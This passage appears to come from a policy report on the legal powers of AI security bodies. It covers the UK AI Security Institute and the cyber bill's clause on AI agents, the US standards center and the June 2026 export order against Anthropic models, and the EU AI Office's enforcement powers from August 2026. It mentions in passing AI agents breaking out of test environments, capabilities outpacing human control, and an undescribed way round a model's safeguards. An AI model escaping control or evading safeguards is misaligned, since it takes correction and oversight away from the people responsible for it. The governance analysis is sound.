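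Several members of the House of Lords tried to change this over the summer. The Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 26 August, includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services the rules cover. Kidron described it as a way to find out whether the bill already covered generative models and AI agents. Grand Committee holds no votes, so members often use amendments there to make a minister explain the government's position.

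Other amendments on the list would have given the institute its own legal functions. One would have removed a small digital company's exemption if the institute or the data-protection regulator found that the company posed a risk out of proportion to its size. Lord Tarassenko wanted digital service providers that rely on AI products to follow guidance from the institute. Baroness Harding wanted the institute to be able to ask for a progress report after a serious incident. None of these amendments would have made the institute a licensing authority for AI models, but they suggest that there are many possible roles between a research group and a full regulator.

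Ministers refused in September to bring AI developers into the bill, despite growing pressure. At the start of that month, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that peers wanted a way to shut down dangerous AI systems as a "vital safety net". On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harm from AI but that no single body coordinates them. The committee wanted those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so, and thought the law let developers pass too much liability to the organisations that use their systems.

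### The clause on AI agents

The government changed course within weeks. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on the loss of control of AI agents, and the Lords agreed the new clause on 26 October. By then the bill had been in Parliament for more than 11 months.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause's official purpose is to learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them from happening again. This is a power to investigate, which would help after an agent had broken out of a test environment. But a government that wanted to examine every frontier model before release would need to show that the clause allowed it.

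Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The two descriptions are compatible if the clause is broad and ministers intend to narrow it through delegated legislation. The limits in that legislation matter more to developers than the clause itself, because they determine which companies must open their systems, to whom, and after what kind of event.

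Ministers have not yet written those limits. Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Ministers will also have to decide whether the institute, an existing cyber regulator or someone else does the inspecting. The institute seems the obvious choice for technical work on agents, but its team is used to working by invitation and would have to learn an inspector's procedures for handling evidence, protecting trade secrets and dealing with a company that objects.

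The bill had not become law by 5 December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords were due to examine amendments from the Commons on 7 December. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government would pass the bill and table another amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. A cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before had made their exclusion awkward.

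Two earlier British laws give a rough idea of how long the regulations could take. Parliament passed an Act on telecoms network security in November 2021, and its main regulations took effect ten and a half months later, in October 2022. An Act on the security of internet-connected products became law in December 2022, and its regulations took effect nearly 17 months later, at the end of April 2024. If the cyber bill becomes law in mid-December 2026 and its AI rules take a similar time, inspectors could start work between late October 2027 and May 2028.

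| Starting date for the count | Authority delay if the rules apply between October 2027 and May 2028 |
|---|---|
| July 2024, first promise of requirements on developers | About 39 to 46 months |
| October 2026, ministers table the clause | About 12 to 19 months |

The estimate of 10 to 17 months is rough. Consultation could take longer because AI agents are less familiar than telephone networks, though a serious incident could speed it up. The institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend continued, the length would double two to almost four times during the wait, so rules that described today's agents in detail might be out of date by the time they took effect.

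Ministers declined for most of a year to put AI developers in the bill, but once they tabled the October amendment, it took only a week to get through the Lords. Most of the delay therefore came from waiting for ministers to decide to act, and very little from parliamentary procedure. The regulations are likely to account for most of the remaining delay.

### Ten gaps and a letter

Six days before ministers tabled the clause, a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into AI safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs on 13 October that they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including about how they work with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry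 into AI security risks* (2026) announced that members would test the protections in the cyber bill against this evidence.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The second is the lack of statutory powers to access models. Others include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants independent checks on developers' safety claims, stronger controls on models that companies use internally before release, and protection for whistleblowers.

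MPs kept these items on the list more than three weeks after the Lords had accepted the clause on AI agents. This is a reason to doubt that the clause will give the institute the access the committee wants, even once it is in force.

Some of the ten gaps concern what companies owe their customers or employees, so they are not mandate gaps in the sense used here. The effects of a new statute would vary widely even among the gaps that affect the institute directly.

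| Function | What the institute can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Test it if the developer agrees | A power to require access |
| Learn about incidents | Receive voluntary reports | A duty on developers to report |
| Investigate an agent that escaped control | Work with a developer that cooperates | The bill's final passage, then regulations |
| Prevent a dangerous release | Advise the developer and warn ministers | A power to stop it, and an agreed test of what is too dangerous |

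The institute already tests models regularly, so most of the preparation for a power to require model access is done. The power could have an effect the first time a developer refused, and until then its absence makes little difference. Incident reporting needs more work, because somebody must define an AI incident and have staff ready to read the reports. A power to halt a release would take longest to use properly. The first gap the committee identified is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, and officials could hardly defend a ban in court without one. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that disagreement remains about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

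In 2023 ministers chose not to make the institute responsible for release decisions. Burnham moved some way from that position on 30 November. He told senior MPs that there must be "control at every level", including the ability to intervene when AI goes wrong, and that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories. He presented these as principles for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so he has not yet told the institute to intervene or to check developers' work. If he does, its lack of powers will become a mandate gap.

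Burnham was responding partly to advice from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who had written to him on 29 November. He read MPs a passage in which they judged that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that they were highly uncertain. He also read a passage saying that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

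The letter reached the prime minister and the public within about a day, so the lack of a statute did not delay it. But publication depended on Burnham's agreement. Parliament can give a statutory body an express right to publish its findings, which would matter if a future prime minister disliked them.

The government's immediate response relied on money and persuasion. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and the Prime Minister's Office pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not say how much of this the institute would receive. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a power to require such evaluation.

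### Whether the institute should become a regulator

The case for compulsory powers rests on situations where a developer's interests conflict with the public's. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable and accepted that voluntary cooperation had made it possible. But it argued that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of safety differ. Access alone would not solve the last problem, because a developer can cooperate fully with a test, disagree with the result and still launch the product.

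A company also has much more reason to refuse voluntary testing when it expects a finding that could delay a launch worth billions than when it expects its model to pass. The institute's record of successful agreements is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how developers would behave when they expect a damaging finding, which is the case that worries MPs most.

While questioning Burnham, committee chair Liam Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published report. He asked whether the leading developers would really accept the government's principles. The example only partly supports him. The evaluator, METR, had seen the material before Anthropic removed it from the public version, so a right of access would not have changed much. But no public authority could decide which parts the public needed to see.

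Those who want the institute to stay out of regulation fear that it would lose the trust that makes it useful. A statute can oblige a company to supply a model and specified documents, but it is much harder to oblige its engineers to explain an odd result or mention a problem that nobody has asked about. If the institute could punish companies, their lawyers would probably want to approve every answer. Recruitment might also suffer, because many researchers who would gladly test a new model do not want to write enforcement notices. The committee itself wants to protect both voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent.

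Britain's limited reach is another difficulty, since most of the companies that develop the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. A developer that disliked a British order could delay its launch in Britain and release the model everywhere else. That would protect British users from some direct misuse, but not from attackers abroad who had the model. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the US and China as they build more powerful agents, and that it is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Britain has few frontier developers of its own, so it has a lot to lose if that contact weakens.

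There is little direct evidence that statutory powers would destroy trust, because Britain has never given the institute such powers. Burnham offered slight evidence against the claim when he told MPs that people he had spoken to in the leading companies had said intervention was needed. But supporting guardrails in general commits a company to little, and a company may welcome an international agreement that binds its rivals while resisting a British inspector in its own offices.

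The cyber bill contains a partial answer. The NCSC will receive incident reports, but regulators will enforce the rules, so a technical body can benefit from a legal duty without enforcing it. Parliament could do the same for the institute by giving a minister or a separate regulator the power to require a test, but only after a developer had refused one. Developers would still have some reason for caution, because a bad result might reach the regulator. But tests would still normally take place by agreement, and a refusal could be overruled.

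The dispute over whether Britain should regulate frontier AI does not explain why the promise of early 2025 is still unfulfilled. An Act could avoid that question by making the institute permanent without giving it power to inspect or punish, and opponents of a regulator would have little reason to object.

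## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the dispute over who decides

Since 2024, members of the US Congress have tried without success to pass a modest law that would establish the government's AI testing body in statute without making it a regulator. British ministers have promised the same kind of law but not delivered it. Without such a law, the US body exists at the executive's discretion. Yet in June 2026 the US government used an export law to make a leading AI company withdraw two models, one of which had launched publicly three days earlier. The government's own AI testers seem to have had little influence on the decision.

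### An office inside a standards agency

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. None of these steps required a vote in Congress. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that the center still had no formal authorisation from Congress.

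The center works under NIST's general statutes. NIST's founding act lets it do research and help industry develop standards. A 2020 AI law added a section directing NIST to support voluntary standards for trustworthy AI and to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. These laws clearly allow the center to publish guidance and test models by agreement. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The laws do not oblige a developer to hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. Under the rule in *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n*, the center could not infer such powers from its general purpose.

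### A reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months

The Commerce Department briefly had the power to demand information. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order directed the department to require reports from companies training the largest AI models, including safety test results and the steps they took to protect the models from theft. By late January 2024 the White House said the department was using this authority. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it.

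Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued another order, which CustomsMobile reproduces in its notes to the US Code, requiring officials to immediately review everything the government had done under the revoked order.

The duty therefore took about three months to start, but the president needed only one signature to end it. Critics had doubted that a Cold War law on defence production could support such a duty, though no court decided the question. The act was still in force on the day of the revocation, so the duty ended because of the change of president rather than any change in the law. The testing institute survived only because the new administration chose to keep it.

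### Money as a rival explanation

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives a funding ratio of eight to one. The two funding ratios differ mainly because one includes the loan, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

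Britain's institute has no statutory powers either, so a missing statute cannot explain why it gets more done than the American center. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. These lists are an imperfect measure, since companies choose what to include and the center may report some findings privately, but they fit the budget explanation better than the legal one.

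Some of the center's supporters in government agree that it needs more money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has sponsored several of the bills, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year.

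Congress authorises and funds programmes separately. An authorisation approves a programme and usually suggests how much to spend on it, while an appropriation provides the money. Congress has funded the center without authorising it, and authorising it would not guarantee funding. The law also affects whom the center can hire. NIST may take on no more than 15 specialists outside the ordinary civil-service rules on recruitment and pay, a serious limit when AI companies compete for the same people. Only Congress can raise the cap, so the apparent staffing problem is partly legal.

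### The attempts at a statute

The Senate's commerce committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024, and the House science committee approved a similar bill that September. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Senate bill on 26 February 2026. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the bill would formally establish the center to develop voluntary standards and evaluations, and would create places to test AI systems in partnership with the national laboratories.

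Two more texts followed in June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages, proposed a much larger role for the center. Although Lori Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat, a commission of House Democrats refused to support the draft. Critics outside Congress objected to the draft's three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Transformer judged that this provision left the draft almost no chance in the current Congress.

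Obernolte also sponsored a narrower US House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the science committee approved unanimously in the last week of June.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for evaluating models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Public or voluntarily supplied information, and auditors' reports |
| New duties on developers | None | Large developers publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor; developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
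| Enforcement | None | The center refers cases to the attorney general; fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| Sunset clause | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

The narrower bill was easier to agree on partly because it changes little. It expressly denies the center any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. It also keeps a cap of 15 specially hired experts, which the Great American draft would remove. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the cap on experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. According to Transformer, a House rule also stopped the committee from authorising more money than the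 appropriations committee's ceiling allowed.

Under both texts, no government may use information a developer shares with the center to regulate the activity that information concerns. This should make companies more willing to talk, but it also means a government could not use a document volunteered during testing to support an order against the company that supplied it.

The sunset clauses would matter less for the center than for a coercive power, such as a duty on developers to report incidents. The center already operates without a statute, so a president could keep it running after a statute expired. A reporting duty would be harder to replace.

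By early December 2026 none of these proposals had become law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three much stronger proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, unlike the draft Trahan wrote with Obernolte, would not override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even a quick vote would leave a long authority delay.

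### Three days from launch to withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies were to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Agencies were also to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

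The government stopped relying on consent ten days later. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national used its model Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The licence requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including its customers in Europe.

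The authority delay was close to zero because Congress had passed the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. Under the act's rules, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to publish a regulation first.

It is much less clear whether the law allowed this particular letter. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not specify what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

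The essay also questions whether using a model is an export. Under the rules, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

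The government's best reply is probably that a rival can learn a great deal from a model's answers. A foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the export rules do not count sharing a program's machine-readable form with a foreigner as a release, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review therefore considered the mere possibility of distillation a weak argument.

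The letter shows several of the warning signs that Justice Gorsuch listed in *West Virginia v. EPA*, including an agency's claim to a power it had never claimed before. A customer sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule on them.

### What review existed

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Export licences normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily follow the same process, according to S&P Global (2026). The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to argue that the department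 exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Congress could ask questions about the order but could not quickly suspend it. Two Democrats and two Republicans, including Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the act's procedure for identifying emerging technologies, which includes public notice. They also requested the technical evidence and asked whether other models had the same capability and who in the administration would decide when to restore access.

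Anthropic had little to appeal against because, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. After examining a demonstration, it concluded that the technique found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could not check either side's account without the government's evidence.

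The restrictions lasted 18 days. In a second letter, the department let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It then lifted the limits on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### Who made the decision

Lutnick's department, which includes the center, issued the order, but according to Transformer the center had only a peripheral role. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its head at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business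 leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Kessler gave the committee a different account, saying that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model and that this kind of assessment was the center's job. He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the model's safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported yet another reason from a senior official, who said Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns had damaged trust.

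These accounts are partly compatible. The center may have supplied technical findings that others used, ignored or cited afterwards. But if the company's attitude was a main reason for the order, a better technical assessment would have changed little. The public cannot compare the center's findings with the decision, because that same month the administration stopped the center from publishing model assessments.

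The June order also changed what voluntary testing means. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not volunteer. A developer that agrees to testing under this threat is cooperating less freely than NIST's statutes assume, and the threat comes from a different office from the one doing the testing.

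### The task force and the move towards the White House

The center also lost two directors within months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Fall, his replacement, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Other agencies took a larger part in testing. By August, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a key role in the new voluntary programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wanted access to every AI model. The NSA's involvement makes sense because it has classified knowledge of foreign attackers that the center lacks. But a developer with limited time and engineers may now have to deal with two federal testers, and no statute establishes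 which of them leads.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the job puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. The president can assign such a coordinating role without Congress, but it gives Clayton no new power over AI companies.

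Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The reported friction was therefore between the White House and the department, and there is no sign so far of an open dispute between the center and the NSA.

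By November the arrangement was still informal. Former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office. Some critics feared political advisers would soften findings that displeased the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office with more influence over decisions can also be less free to disagree with them in public.

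### Whether a statute would have changed the outcome

One reading of these events is that the center was weak because it had no statute. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to it, as Transformer put it, and the White House could remove its director, stop its reports and reassign its staff without asking Congress. The House bill would help with some of this by requiring the White House to include the center's director in any interagency AI policy process it convenes, and by letting the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. The director could also publish evaluations, but would need developers' consent to publish information that came from them.

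The other reading is that the White House would have bypassed the center even with the bill in force. The seat in White House discussions would have helped the center little in June if, as Kessler said, nobody held an interagency review. The bill lets the commerce secretary appoint the director but does not restrict the director's removal, so Burns could have lost the job just as quickly. It allows publication but does not require it, so a director who wants to keep the job may choose not to publish. The export-control bureau has had detailed powers from Congress for years, but according to Transformer, people in the White House still shaped its decision.

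The second reading explains the June order better. The government already had a tester and a fast legal tool, and nothing suggests that a statute for the center would have made it act sooner. The first reading better explains the center's slower decline, because a permanent office with a protected budget could more easily recruit staff and keep them through a change of director, though funding could have achieved much of this without a new law.

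A different statute might have changed the June decision. Congress could require the center to write an assessment before the government restricts a model, and let the developer see and challenge it. An emergency order could take effect immediately and lapse unless the assessment followed within a few days, so the requirement would not have to slow the response to a real danger. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process based on technical facts. The bill that the House committee approved unanimously contains no such process.

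## The same functions with and without legal authority

Three sets of events in 2025 and 2026 come fairly close to a test of how legal authority affects AI security work, though no government has deliberately run one by giving two similar bodies the same job and only one of them a legal power. British and European bodies sought models from the same developers. The EU's AI Office supervised the same companies before and after its powers began. American firms shared data about cyberattacks before, during and after a lapse in the law that protects them when they do so.

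### Who received the models, and when

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could outperform people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It did not release the first version, Mythos Preview, to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything comparable.

Britain's AISI, which has no statutory powers, reported its first test results the same month. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites the institute's finding that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cyber tasks more than 70% of the time.

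The EU spent the spring asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. By May the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament on 6 May that the talks had not yet produced access. Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA to Glasswing at the end of the month, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the agreement on 1 June.

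ENISA then waited more than three months. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5, a later version, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA had it within about a week.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Model | What happened | Power to require access |
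|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | UK institute | Mythos Preview | Reported test results | None |
| By early May | Commission and AI Office | Mythos Preview | Several meetings, no access | Not until August |
| About 11 May | Commission | A new OpenAI model with cyber skills | OpenAI offered access | Not until August |
| 1 June | ENISA | Mythos | News of Anthropic's offer | Not until August |
| Days before 12 June | US center | Fable 5 | Apparently tested it | None |
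| By 10 September | ENISA | Mythos 5 | Testing under way | The Commission has it, ENISA does not |
| By 10 September | ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Testing under way | The Commission has it, ENISA does not |
| 10–13 November | UK institute | GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested it before release | None |

The table leaves out other countries' institutes that have no clear public date of access.

In April neither Britain nor the EU could require Anthropic to hand over anything, so legal status cannot explain the gap in the spring. Anthropic decided whom to admit and kept the group small, citing the risk of misuse. Most of the early partners were American, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The programme later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO, which has no authority over AI developers.

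AISI probably had two advantages. It had tested unreleased models by agreement since 2024, so Anthropic knew its staff and how they handled sensitive systems. It was also the one obvious recipient, whereas in May the Commission had not yet decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or one of its own departments should receive the model OpenAI was offering. A government can make that kind of choice without a new law.

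The wait over the summer had several causes. The Commission's confirmation came 101 days after the news of Anthropic's offer, and US export controls on Mythos 5 applied for 18 of those days. The controls may have delayed ENISA for longer than that, because Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that after the government lifted them, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. But they are unlikely to account for most of the delay, since the two sides were still arguing about terms. According to heise online, one open question in June was how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Techzine reports that the nature and scope of ENISA's access remained in dispute for months.

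Comparing the two developers removes some of these complications. Under the same law, the same agency received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in about a week and Anthropic's Mythos 5 after more than three months. OpenAI had offered the Commission access in May, when no EU body could demand it, so the new powers do not fully explain its speed in September. Astra was also easier to share because OpenAI had already put it on sale, while Anthropic had never made Mythos 5 generally available. Even so, the agency received Astra later than AISI, which had access before release.

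The Commission's power to require access to models took effect on 2 August, 39 days before it confirmed ENISA's testing. The Commission has not said that the law compelled Anthropic to provide access, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, credited "constructive collaboration" with the company. The prospect of the power may still have influenced Anthropic's earlier offer of access. In May, Regnier had said that the Commission would, if necessary, make sure it received access once its powers began. Anthropic made its offer within weeks, but members of the European Parliament were also pressing for access at the time, and Commission officials had just flown to San Francisco to ask for it.

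The power would also have been poorly suited to what ENISA wanted. It lets the Commission evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the AI Act, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. ENISA joined a programme for using Mythos defensively, to find weaknesses in software. Nothing in the Act clearly lets the EU requisition a model for that work, and it is uncertain how far the power applies to a model that its developer has not put on the general market. ENISA may therefore have been able to get access only by agreement, both before and after August.

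Access to a model also goes out of date when a newer version is released. Techzine reports that ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1 and, citing a single unnamed insider, that AISI did not either. If the claim about AISI is right, neither long experience of voluntary testing nor the AI Act was enough to get a European public body the latest version that September. Mythos 5.1 had different safeguards from Mythos 5, so results from one might not hold for the other.

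It is hard to say what the EU lost by waiting. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already repairing their systems successfully with less advanced models. CEPS was more worried, arguing that the EU had to wait its turn to examine a threat to its own infrastructure and that Washington could cut off that access overnight. It thought existing law mostly covered the problem, so it wanted the AI Office to have enough expertise to evaluate cyber capabilities itself, rather than a new law.

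### The AI Office before and after 2 August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes that year as a deliberate period of adjustment. The delay also allows a useful comparison, because the powers of the Commission's AI Office changed on a known date while the office itself, the companies and most of the rules stayed the same.

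During that first year the AI Office relied on informal contact. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, found its approach very cooperative. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, 22 days after the powers took effect. That is fast compared with the agencies that needed a year or more to start work after their laws passed. The office could use the adjustment period to hire staff and draft questions, so little of its preparation had to wait for the powers.

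The powers are in four articles of the Act, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out in order of severity.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | Requests from 24 August onwards |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
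| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

A formal request differs from an informal one mainly because a bad answer can lead to a fine. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. A company that ignores a first request is not fined immediately. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a penalty if it ignores that one too. Before ordering a company to change or withdraw a model, the Commission would normally open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

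The August requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Others had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv gives that number for the copyright questions alone, so the safety questions may have gone to far fewer companies.

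Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the office had not sent the safety questions to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. For copyright, it wrote to companies that had not published a required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The office thus used its new power first where informal contact was missing or had failed. This choice makes sense, but it makes voluntary and compulsory answers harder to compare. If the companies that received formal requests give worse answers than the others, that may be because they were less cooperative to begin with.

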